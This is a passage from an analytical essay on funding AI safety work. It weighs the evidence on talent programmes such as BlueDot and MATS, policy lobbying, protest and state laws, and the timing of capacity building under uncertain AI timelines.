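BlueDot's course cost roughly £150,000, or about £440 per student. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 students counted as working in the field, or £7,500 for each of the 20 whose entry BlueDot credits to the course. Either figure is small compared with a researcher's annual salary, although both leave out the cost of any later training. The course may also have helped the other 85 start sooner. If each began six months earlier, they added about 43 years of work. The 20 would add 200 years if each stayed for ten. BlueDot's own staff made these judgements. They first wrote that most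 of the 20 would not be in the field without the course, but their conclusion counts all of them.

MATS, the mentoring programme, works with people who are further along. In its 2024 alumni survey, 78 per cent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The combined figure is hard to interpret, because "possibly" could mean a 5 per cent chance. MATS also reports that 10 per cent of alumni thought the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 per cent by one to six months.

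MATS asked participants in the winter 2023–24 programme what they would have done that winter instead, which is a more useful question. Twenty-four per cent said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, 13 per cent that they might have done it with one, and 21 per cent that they might have worked at a technology company on something else. Participants could choose more than one answer, so the figures do not show exactly how many would have stayed outside the field, but a sizeable minority were evidently going to do similar work anyway.

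A 2025 MATS survey asked alumni how the programme had helped them. In their answers, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Better skills can improve a graduate's research, while a stronger CV mainly helps the graduate win a job, possibly one that someone just as good would otherwise have got. MATS treats the answers as an upper limit on its impact, because successful alumni are more likely to respond.

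A few alumni may account for much of a training programme's benefit. Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, says the organisation would not exist without MATS. McAleese's list puts Apollo's staff at 19, more people than many training programmes can be credited with adding to the field. Founders may overstate a programme's role out of gratitude, but they know better than anyone what they were planning before they joined.

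In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked the published evidence from 17 programmes that had together received at least $70 million. None had compared its participants with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot, for instance, now advertises that 25 per cent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term. Its older report on the 2022 course is much more informative.

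As Thomas-Walters points out, a graduate who gets a job adds to the field only if they would not have entered it otherwise and nobody equally good would have taken the job. If half the graduates would have entered anyway, and equally good candidates would have filled half of the remaining jobs, 100 placements add only 25 workers. Programmes seldom investigate who else employers would have hired, because that means questioning employers as well as former students.

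Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme's main aim is to speed up the careers of very strong candidates, even if many would have entered the field eventually. Other readers added that programmes introduce future co-founders to each other and save employers time by screening applicants. These benefits are real but worth less than a new career, because someone who starts a year early adds one year of work rather than the thirty of a full career.

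Programmes could settle much of the argument by following up the applicants they narrowly rejected. One organiser objected that the three best participants in a group of 15 may matter more than the other 12 combined, and that no rejected applicant resembles them. Thomas-Walters answered that such people are the most likely to enter the field without a programme. Most programmes are too small to give a clear result alone, so they would need to pool their data.

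Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* is an outside evaluation of a programme that helps newcomers start research projects. They worked for a research firm that the camp's organisers had paid and whose directors were former participants. They still warned that people who seemed to make great progress at the camp might not have needed it, because it attracts those who are already interested.

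Recruitment therefore looks cheap if a programme changes even a small proportion of careers, as BlueDot's 2022 course probably did. The case is weaker for programmes that admit only the most committed applicants, unless they greatly improve those applicants' work.

### The case against growth

Movement building loses value when recruits leave. Sempere assumes that 5 per cent of members leave each year. At that rate, members stay for 20 years on average, and a movement of 10,000 must recruit 500 people a year to keep its size. If 20 per cent left each year, members would stay for only five years on average, and most of the benefit of recruiting them would be lost. Direct work is safer in this respect, since a finished paper remains useful after its author changes career.

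The early figures on retention are fairly encouraging. MATS reports that 61 per cent of participants in its spring 2024 extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and another 22 per cent were doing some related work. In its alumni survey that year, 49 per cent of respondents had a job or internship in AI alignment or control and 29 per cent were researching alignment independently. Only 46 per cent of alumni answered, so if all the rest had left the field, 36 per cent of alumni would have remained. The true figure is probably higher, but nobody has followed these people for the twenty years relevant to the models.

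Growth also takes up the time of existing members, who have to train the new ones. Wiblin (2015) made this point when he set out the case against growth in a talk to effective altruists. The demand on existing members' time now seems to be a serious constraint in AI safety. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations lacked senior researchers to supervise the juniors who wanted to join. Many therefore hired only people who could work with little guidance.

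Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier. If employers cannot supervise these graduates, training another junior researcher may add almost nothing. Interviewees also expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years as AI takes over more of the work.

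This is a reason to recruit different people, not necessarily to stop recruiting. An experienced manager who can supervise five juniors makes those juniors more valuable, which is an example of complementarity. Experienced managers are harder to attract than students, however, because they often have to leave senior jobs elsewhere. Programmes could also train some graduates to manage research projects.

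Newcomers may change the movement as well as enlarge it. If thousands of people join because of one popular issue, they may gradually redirect money and attention towards it. Organisers can reduce this risk by expanding the movement slowly enough to explain its aims and methods. But newcomers are sometimes right to want change, and if a movement admits only people who already agree with it, its members will find its mistakes harder to see.

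A bad reputation could do more lasting damage, as in the example of the stunt. Officials may not take a subject seriously if they mostly hear from its many enthusiastic amateurs rather than its few experts. This is a stronger objection to mass publicity than to a course for a few hundred people, who learn the subject before they speak about it. But if campaigners are too cautious and avoid every claim that might offend someone, they may never tell people how serious they think the danger is.

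The most worrying possibility is that recruits will use their training to build more powerful AI. Defenders of training programmes reply that safety research gains more from each extra person because it is a much smaller field. Suppose 10,000 researchers are making AI more powerful and 1,000 are making it safer. If a programme adds 500 people to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1.

The reply is still fairly strong even if the extra AI researchers make AI dangerous sooner. Suppose AI becomes dangerous after 100,000 researcher-years of work on its abilities. Without the programme, this takes 10 years, and safety researchers do 10,000 researcher-years of work in that time. With the programme, it takes about 9.5 years, but safety researchers do nearly 14,300 researcher-years of work. In this example, a programme increases the safety work done in time as long as more than one in eleven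 of its graduates goes into safety. Only 1.4 per cent of respondents to the 2024 MATS survey said they were working on making AI more capable.

That survey may miss people who left for AI companies and no longer wanted to answer questions about safety. The calculation also leaves out what governments could have done with the lost six months and counts every researcher as equally productive. If one graduate who joined an AI company made a discovery that brought the danger forward by another three years, the whole gain in safety research would disappear.

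## Policy work and public advocacy

A government can make every AI company or DNA laboratory take precautions that many would otherwise skip. Donors who want such rules can pay experts to advise officials, lobbyists to persuade legislators, or campaigners to build public support.

### From money to a changed decision

Expert advisers study a problem, work out a rule and explain it to people who could adopt it. Their work probably fails most often at adoption, because an official can understand a proposal and still have a reason to reject it. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), for example, the Center for American Progress proposed a new committee of Congress to deal with AI systems that automate AI research. But a better-argued paper would not change the motive of some incoming committee leaders, who were already lobbying against a select panel on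 AI to protect their own committees' powers, according to a report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Lobbyists meet legislators, suggest wording for bills and ask for votes. They tend to fail late, because opponents can stop a bill at any stage. In 2025 the US Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to "countries of concern". Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators from the two chambers dropped it from the final defence bill. If a bill has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of five stages, it becomes law about a third of the time. An opponent who cuts the chance at one stage to 20 per cent lowers the overall chance to 8 per cent.

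Campaigners take a longer route, through public opinion, and usually struggle most to turn that opinion into law. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Yet the main federal measure of 2026 was an accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September. It is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

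The November 2026 elections removed some obstacles to AI legislation. Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 seats in the House. A bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get them. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even with every Democrat in favor, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects more success with measures that both parties already like, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft by foreign governments.

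### The case for moving money from research to policy

Some donors think the next dollar should now go to policy work rather than technical research. They argue that companies can ignore a safety technique unless a law requires it, and that researchers are unlikely to solve alignment before AI becomes dangerous. A law that slowed development would give researchers more time. These donors also point out that technical research receives far more money than policy work.

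Suppose alignment research succeeds only if total spending reaches some unknown amount. An extra donation then matters only if it carries spending past that amount. Say the field will spend $1 billion, and our best guess of the amount needed is $100 billion, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Research then has about a 2.3 per cent chance of success, and another $10 million raises this by 0.023 percentage points. If the best guess were $1 billion instead, the same gift would add 0.17 percentage points, about seven times as much. Spending the $10 million on a campaign that raised the chance of passing an equally valuable law by 0.1 percentage points would do more good than research in the first case but less in the second.

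In 2024, one small donor built a rough model comparing policy work with research and found policy about three times as cost-effective. Research was more cost-effective if alignment had close to an even chance of success without government help. The donor admitted to guessing the inputs and to choosing policy before building the model.

The same donor then spent an hour or two reviewing each of 28 organisations. The top choice was a tiny project to test which messages about AI risk persuade people, because it was cheap and could improve everyone else's campaigns. PauseAI US, which organises protests, came second, ahead of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress; Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers; and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had recently turned to communications. PauseAI US still got $30,000 of the $40,000, partly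 because the donor did not want to provide too much of the top project's budget.

The ranking depended on a few contestable judgements. The donor valued advocacy above policy research, believing that any reasonable regulation would be much better than none and that better drafting would add less. The donor also avoided groups that Open Philanthropy had funded, because they thought it favoured respectable organisations that played down the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks a badly written law could do lasting damage, or who trusts Open Philanthropy's staff, would use the same facts to produce a very different ranking.

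A newer version of the argument is based on American tax law. Ordinary charities, known as 501(c)(3)s, may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. 501(c)(4) organisations can lobby without limit, but donors cannot deduct their gifts and most private foundations can give them little. The AI industry spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which supporters of this argument describe as the largest of its kind in AI safety, spent $310,000.

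Losing the tax deduction costs less than donors may expect. Someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. If the donor gave $658,750 to a lobbying group instead, the group would need to do only about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to match the charity.

The gap in funding is easy to exaggerate, though. Supporters first counted only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving's AI fund made in 2025, but they had searched for the word "policy" and missed at least five others of more than $1 million each. Those five went to charities, so lobbying may still be short of money. But a small budget doesn't prove that the next dollar would do much good, particularly if companies can outspend any campaign that worries them.

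A more basic objection is that policy work and alignment research depend on each other. A law that delays dangerous AI by five years is much less valuable if nobody spends those years on alignment. A donor who is convinced that policy is underfunded has a reason to move some money there, but a community that moved all of its money would gain time without funding the research needed to use it.

### Allies and enemies

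Critics of public campaigning often compare it with environmentalism. In their view, the AI safety community has done well because talented engineers enjoy spending time with its members and learn from them. If it became a broad protest movement, it might drive these engineers away and start opposing useful research, as some environmentalists opposed nuclear power. One researcher who made this argument in 2023 worked at OpenAI and acknowledged the conflict of interest.

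Environmentalism is an odd cautionary example, however, because it also built alliances between groups with different interests, made pollution a national issue and helped move huge sums into clean energy. Critics reply that funding is less likely to produce a breakthrough in alignment than a wind farm, so AI safety has more to lose from driving away good researchers.

Campaigners could also lose the goodwill of AI companies. Suppose a company would have put 20 per cent of its AI systems' research time into safety at the most dangerous moment, but chooses 10 per cent because its executives see safety advocates as political enemies. Several modest laws might not make up for the difference. Campaigners answer that any effective rule will cost companies money, so a campaign that never annoys them is probably asking for too little.

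Opinion polls have weakened the worry about the wider public. According to Wiblin, 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly. Cotton-Barratt warns that early publicity can put off future supporters. This warning applies best to subjects most people haven't yet considered, which no longer include AI but may still include engineered pandemics or risks that sound more exotic.

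### What other movements achieved

The effect of protests on opinion is hard to measure because people are more likely to protest where opinion is already changing. Economists get around this by comparing places where rain kept people at home with places where it didn't. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) applies this method to the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held across the country on 15 April 2009. Which counties had rain that day was more or less random, so if the dry counties later voted differently, the rallies are a likely cause.

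In *Do protests work?*, Dickens reviewed five studies that use the weather in this way. He had donated to PauseAI US and disclosed that he hoped to find that protests work.

| Protest | Estimated effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share up 1.6 points | Measures votes, not laws |
| Women's March, 2017 | Women candidates' vote share up 2.5 points | Rain alone did not predict attendance, so the researchers combined several kinds of weather |
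| First Earth Day, 1970 | Favourable attitudes to environmental protection up 0.9 points | Statistically significant only among people who were under 20 |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share up 2.7 points | Weather in the weeks before the protests often "predicted" the vote too |
| Violent civil rights-era protests, 1960s | Democratic share among white voters down 5.6 points | Covers only violent protests |

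The Tea Party result is among the strongest. The researchers repeated the analysis with rain on 627 other dates, and almost none predicted the vote as well as rain on the day of the rallies. Each extra protester was associated with about 12.6 extra Republican votes. The Democratic vote did not fall, so the rallies probably got existing supporters to vote and changed few minds.

Researchers may also have left disappointing results unpublished. Dickens checked how much this could matter by adding an imaginary study with no effect for each real one. His combined estimate of the effect per protester fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant. In *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), a statistician distrusts the use of rain to estimate the effect of protests, seeing it as an attempt to get something for nothing. Rain can change a rally's mood and television coverage as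 well as its size, so dividing the effect by the number of protesters who stayed away may be misleading.

Even if the numbers are right, they apply poorly to AI protests. Every protest in the table belonged to a large American movement, and the peaceful ones made demands that millions of people already supported. At 12.6 votes per protester, a march of 500 people would produce about 6,300 votes, which is negligible in a national election. Tea Party supporters also had an obvious party to vote for. Republican and Democratic voters are about equally worried about AI, so a protest that raised turnout might not help advocates of regulation in either party. None of the five studies tested whether protests change policy, and Dickens agrees with an earlier review by the research group Social Change Lab that confidence on this point should be low.

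One critic, commenting on *Protest movements*, objected that Social Change Lab's review had judged the strength of evidence by the number of supporting studies. If researchers ran 1,000 studies of a useless tactic, about 50 would find a statistically significant effect by chance.

Some experiments measure politicians' responses more directly. Ozden (2021), in *A case for nonviolent protest*, cites two American studies in which emails and phone calls from grassroots groups made legislators significantly more likely to support a policy. This evidence applies better to AI safety, because AI safety groups also organise letters and calls to legislators. Ozden also describes a study of Belgian politicians, who said that protests affected which issues they thought important and how they intended to vote. Large protests with a united message had the most influence. But the politicians knew that researchers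 were testing them, and stating an intention did not commit them to voting that way.

Comparisons between protest and lobbying are much weaker. Ozden estimated that Extinction Rebellion, a British climate movement, was 12 times as cost-effective as a leading climate policy charity, with a range from 0.4 to 32 times. He had worked for the movement, and the estimate depends on how much credit the movement deserves for British climate targets. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) cites a finding that US states with more climate protests had lower emissions between 1990 and 2007, while the number of environmental lobby groups had no significant effect. The fund pays for climate protests, and lobby groups may gather in the states with the most pollution, which would hide any effect they have on emissions.

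### The 2026 letter from AI company staff

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that companies might soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) stressed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Some headlines misreported this as a call to slow down immediately.

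The letter could plausibly make a difference because no company wants to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly to help establish common knowledge that the companies might need to coordinate. An executive who privately favours a slower pace learns from such a letter that people at rival companies favour it too. A day later, Zvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter, which he called the most important open letter in years.

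But the companies might have moved in this direction anyway. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) linked the letter to a serious security incident at OpenAI, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) pointed to a summer of unsettling advances in AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the day after publication that he had already discussed the need to slow down. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The companies may therefore have given their endorsements because their leaders already agreed, rather than because their staff had persuaded them.

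Federal policy changed much less than the companies' public statements. The September accord imposed no regulation but left it possible. The letter probably helped make a coordinated slowdown a respectable subject, but it has probably had very little effect on government policy so far. Donors would also struggle to repeat it, because its influence came from where the signatories worked.

### State laws

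A well-organised group can help get a bill through a legislature and still fail to make it law. The Center for AI Safety drafted the original version of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the risks of the most powerful AI systems. In one poll of voters, supporters outnumbered opponents by two and a half to one. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

California later enacted another AI safety law from Senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois with SB 315. Campaigners can reasonably say that SB 1047 helped these laws pass. But the later bills may also have passed because they required less, because public concern had grown, or because states were copying each other. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew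 Gounardes led the effort, and a determined legislator may need little help from a charity. To find out how much a charity contributed, a funder could compare successive drafts of a bill and ask the legislators' staff where each change came from.

The state laws have affected the debate in Washington. In 2026 two members of the House published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would turn the most ambitious state rules into federal law and fund the federal centre that tests AI systems. In return, it would override many state laws on AI development. Without the state laws, the AI industry would have had much less reason to accept federal rules. Prominent safety groups rejected the deal anyway, hoping for better terms later, and one ran advertisements against a sponsor.

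The legislators behind the state laws do not think those laws are enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (September 2026) called on AI companies to negotiate a common pace of development that independent parties could verify. They wrote that such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

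### How much money can policy groups use?

Policy groups may soon have more money than they can spend well. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become very rich when the companies go public, and to spend some of that wealth on politics. He warns that only a few advocacy organisations in Washington are ready to receive the money.

A new group can't fix this just by hiring quickly. People in Washington are suspicious of newcomers with large budgets, so a group needs a track record, respected senior staff and messages it has already tested, all of which take time. Leicht also thinks returns fall sharply once a group has persuaded some politicians to care about AI safety. After that, extra money mostly goes into helping them win elections, which is expensive and often fails.

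His main example is the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Bores ran for Congress. Public First, a network that supports AI safety, spent heavily to elect him, while Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, spent heavily against him. Despite about $19 million in support, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start. One adviser to donors had estimated that gifts to politicians and political committees do about five times as much good as gifts to the best advocacy groups. A single defeat cannot refute that estimate, but it shows how easily opponents can cancel the effect of a large sum. If every extra $1 million provokes $500,000 of opposing spending, and attacks are twice as effective per dollar, the net effect is zero.

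The fight may also have discouraged other politicians from taking a position on AI. Leicht writes that congressional leaders are encouraging members to avoid doing so, because any race that attracts AI money tends to become a contest about AI.

The few available budgets suggest that the field's capacity is small and uneven. The Center for AI Policy wanted $1.6 million for 2025 and was well short of it in late 2024, so a modest donor could have helped. ControlAI, which has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in several countries, now accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more. Anthropic gave $20 million to a single advocacy organisation. Moving 1 per cent of the $1.85 billion in AI safety grants that Manifund expects for 2026 into advocacy would provide about 60 times what the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent on lobbying in 2025.

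Leicht considers the shortage of skilled staff a serious bottleneck, partly because the best political operatives will not let donors dictate their tactics. But a British lobbyist with five or six years' experience reported finding only one or two suitable openings in AI safety in the previous six to twelve months. Both accounts could be true if the field has too few established organisations to hire the people who want to join.

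Some strategists would rather concentrate the new money on one political committee and one plan, because they think Democrats are the most likely to regulate AI and cannot win without allies such as labour unions. Leicht takes this seriously but prefers a politically varied set of groups, which would be harder to attack as a single bloc. He admits that he is biased because he liked the federal draft that the established groups helped to defeat. Under either approach, he suggests that existing funders pay now for founders, polling and early message testing, and that future donors announce what they intend to support before they have the money, so that experienced people have a reason to start building.

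## When to build capacity and when to use it

Capacity includes founders, tested messages and experienced staff, which people build up now to reduce risk later. A new training programme has time to produce benefits many times greater than the resources put into it if a danger is thirty years away, but its first graduates may arrive too late to help if the danger is only two years away.

### Five effects of timing

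Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) describes five effects that make an hour of work more valuable in some years than in others.

The effect he called nearsightedness favours waiting, because people understand distant dangers poorly. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn afterwards that another kind was the real problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. If she had waited until the danger was closer, she could have made a better choice about what to work on.

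Ord's other effects favour an early start. Course setting means finding out whether a community is heading in the right direction, and correcting it if not. If a movement is training specialists for the wrong risk, it will train more of them every year until someone notices. Self-improvement means lasting gains in what a person or organisation can do. A degree at 22 is worth more than the same degree at 50 because the graduate has more years to use it.

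Saving money or recruiting people now increases the labour available later. Savings that earn 3 per cent a year above inflation will pay for twice as much work in about 24 years, and a group whose recruits bring in others can grow faster than that for a while.

Serial depth is the number of stages that have to be done in sequence. If a safety method needs four two-year stages of research, somebody has to start eight years before it is needed, and a hundred extra researchers in the final year won't help. Ord was least sure about this effect, because the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years early.

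When Ord wrote, the median date in a survey of 174 experts for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading AI researchers. That left 25 to 35 years, long enough for growth to compound and for research on specific problems to be badly misdirected. He guessed that doing such research early might yield less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might produce ten times as much value. Money and political influence are less likely to be misdirected, since people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. He therefore wanted each type of labour done when it had a comparative advantage, with direction, self-improvement and growth over the next decade and most research on specific risks after that. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was real, give the subject academic credibility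 or attract supporters.

Nearsightedness has been a real problem. Much of today's concern comes from large language models, which did not exist in 2014, so nobody could have tested safeguards on them then. Researchers still use some of the early work, though, including that on corrigibility.

It is harder to say whether the community should have put more into growth. Twelve years later, an editor revived the Global Priorities Project version of Ord's essay on a discussion forum and asked readers whether the past decade's choices had been right. One replied that the community still had less talent and power than it needed to address the problems, and had several times taken people and energy from projects that were growing well. MATS found a shortage of senior AI safety researchers in 2025, which fits this view, since someone who entered the field in 2014 would be senior by now. But more recruiting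 in 2014 would have left fewer people to do the early research that gave newcomers a field to join.

### Dangers that arrive early

A plan that takes twenty years cannot help with a disaster that comes in ten. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) used this point to argue for more direct work in the short term than Ord's reasoning implied. Only people working now can do anything about a risk that arrives soon, whereas many others will have a chance to work on the risks of the 2060s.

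He compared an early problem, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with a late problem, in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. In simple form, his model is

value of early work ÷ value of late work = (p_early/p_late) × (n_early/n_late) × (r_late/r_early).

Here p is the chance of having to face the problem, n measures how well people can aim their work on it today, and r is the total effort it will have received by the time anyone needs the solution. The last ratio is inverted because of diminishing returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt assumes that an extra hour is worth a tenth as much if the problem will receive ten times the effort.

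He asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were that the early problem was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that today's work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and that the late problem would receive ten times the effort. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an hour spent on the early problem was about three times as valuable as one spent on the late problem, even though most people thought AI would come late.

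This leaves out growth by assuming that work today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model goes to the opposite extreme. Work on each problem grows exponentially, so anyone who raises the total by 1 per cent today keeps it 1 per cent higher for ever. The boost is worth the same whenever people need the solution, so future crowding makes no difference. An hour is a larger percentage of the total on whichever problem has had less work so far, so it achieves more there. The median estimate was that the late problem had already received three times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. On this model, work on the late problem was about one and a half times as valuable.

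Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results and leaned weakly towards more work on early AI. The estimates vary too much to justify a firmer conclusion. His colleagues' guesses about how much more effort the late problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times, and putting those figures into the first model gives about 0.5 and 10.

Early arrival now looks much more likely than it did in 2015. Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in 2035, and many forecasters now think AI has a good chance of transforming the world by then. If the other estimates still hold, the second model also favours the early problem once early arrival is more than a third as likely as late arrival.

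### Broad timelines

Ord returned to the subject in 2026 with a forecast for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans to reduce the risk have to take effect before it is reached. His median date is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves about a one-in-ten chance that it arrives sooner and the same chance that it arrives later. In July 2026 he said he couldn't rule out its arriving in nine months.

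Even people known for expecting advanced AI soon are very uncertain about when it will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo led the writing of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. In the forecast that Ord cites, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. He considers 2028 the single most likely year, but puts the chance of arrival by then at only 27 per cent. At the other end of the debate, the forecaster Ege Erdil gave 2045 as his median for the full automation of remote work.

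Ord concludes that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts disagree, and someone outside the debate has little basis for choosing between them. That seems right for most donors and officials, though some of the disagreement comes from definitions. For example, software could replace every remote worker without being able to take over the world. Forecasts also change quickly. Researchers at leading AI conferences shortened theirs by about 30 per cent between 2022 and 2023, so a plan tied to a single date can soon become obsolete.

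When a forecast covers a wide range of dates, people should prepare for both early and late ones rather than pick the date that suits them. Ord imagines a town beside a volcano where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now, because one year is too short to build earthworks that could divert the lava. It should also start building the earthworks, in case it has ten years.

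### Hedging and betting

Hedging against early AI means giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for it. Betting on early AI means acting as if it were certain. Suppose a donor with $100 million thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of transformative AI within five years. Putting $35 million into work that produces results within that time would be a hedge. Putting in $95 million would be a bet, because it would leave only $5 million for plans that need longer, even though there is an 80 per cent chance that they will have more than five years.

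Ord thinks governments hedge far too little. He suspects people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging, but he isn't sure, because nobody can see all of their work. One reader disagreed, pointing out that many of them research problems other than alignment without asking how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon.

Ord fears the neglect of work that takes years to pay off, such as starting a research field or an organisation, building a movement, doing foundational research, finishing a doctorate or rising to a senior post in government. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice* because he thought AI might be too close, and he now considers it one of the best things he has done. In 2009 he also helped launch Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord chose these two successes himself,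 so they show what slow work can achieve rather than what it usually achieves.

If AI comes late, it will also arrive under different conditions. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one new president, and different companies may lead the industry. Some policies could even help if AI comes early but do harm if it comes late. For example, American controls on chip exports slow China down at first, but they also give it a reason to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 it would have had 13 years to do so.

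Reputation is another reason not to plan only for early AI. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that a large, confident effort aimed at early AI could look silly if AI didn't arrive by the expected date, and that people might then ignore warnings about the more likely later danger. He thought campaigners could guard against this, but they would have to make clear that early arrival is possible rather than expected, which is hard to convey in a headline.

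### How much better must slow work be?

Suppose a programme does nothing until year d, and achieves nothing at all if transformative AI comes first. To be as good as immediate work, it must be worth

1 ÷ P(AI arrives after year d)

times as much when it does pay off. The table applies this to both forecasts, starting from 2026.

| Forecast | Programme pays off after | Chance that AI has not come first | Value needed, compared with immediate work |
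|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 3 years | 90% | 1.1 times |
| Ord | 5 years | 80% | 1.25 times |
| Ord | 12 years | 50% | 2 times |
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 50% | 2 times |
| Kokotajlo | 7 years | 37% | 2.7 times |
| Kokotajlo | 11 years | 24% | 4.2 times |

Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. To be worth writing, it would need to do only a quarter more good than what the author could do immediately on Ord's AI forecast, but more than twice as much on Kokotajlo's. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be their best about half the time after they account for AI.

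For some other risks, the correction is negligible. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* notes that the risk from asteroids stays roughly constant over time. If natural disasters have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction each century, a telescope that takes ten years to build loses about a ten-millionth of its expected value to the chance that extinction comes first.

The formula leaves out a lot. Real programmes pay off gradually, so a new institute might do a little good in its second year and most of its good in its tenth. Programmes also fail for ordinary reasons, and if one has only an even chance of surviving until it pays off, the value it needs doubles. Some slow work would still help after transformative AI arrives, since people will have to decide how to use it, and that lowers the value needed. Most importantly, the formula treats immediate work as equally valuable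 whenever AI arrives, but people who want to concentrate on short timelines think it is worth much more if AI comes soon.

### The case for concentrating on short timelines

This case can be made without being sure that AI will come soon. Multiplier's *Timelines to what*, a 2026 blog post, bases it on the forecast of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who sees about a 25 per cent chance that AI research will be fully automated by September 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by March 2031. If AI comes later, world leaders and many other people will have joined the effort by then, so one more person today matters less. Work to prepare for early AI is also easier to target, because we probably know which companies will build it, roughly how, and which politicians will be in charge.

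Other supporters add that AI would be more dangerous if it came early, so there would be more risk to reduce. They also expect work aimed at early AI to remain useful if AI comes late, while plans made for the 2040s would often be useless if it came in 2028.

The break-even formula can include this. If immediate work is worth L times as much when AI arrives before year d as when it arrives later, the slow programme must be worth

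1 + L × P(before d) ÷ P(after d)

times as much as immediate work is worth in the later case. With L = 1 this is the same as the earlier formula. With L = 3, a programme that pays off at the median date needs to be four times as valuable, not twice. Ord's five-year book would need to be 1.75 times as valuable instead of 1.25.

Multiplier applies the same idea to someone who could start an entry-level policy job in 2027 or spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree. The degree would make her 40 per cent more effective from 2029 to the end of 2036. Following Greenblatt, the post assumes that 15 per cent of the important decisions about AI fall before 2029, 25 per cent between 2029 and 2032, 20 per cent between 2033 and 2036, and the rest later. By studying, she misses the first 15 points but gains 18, which is 40 per cent of the next 45, so the degree is slightly better. If work before 2029 counts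 three times as much, she misses 45 points to gain 18, and the job is better.

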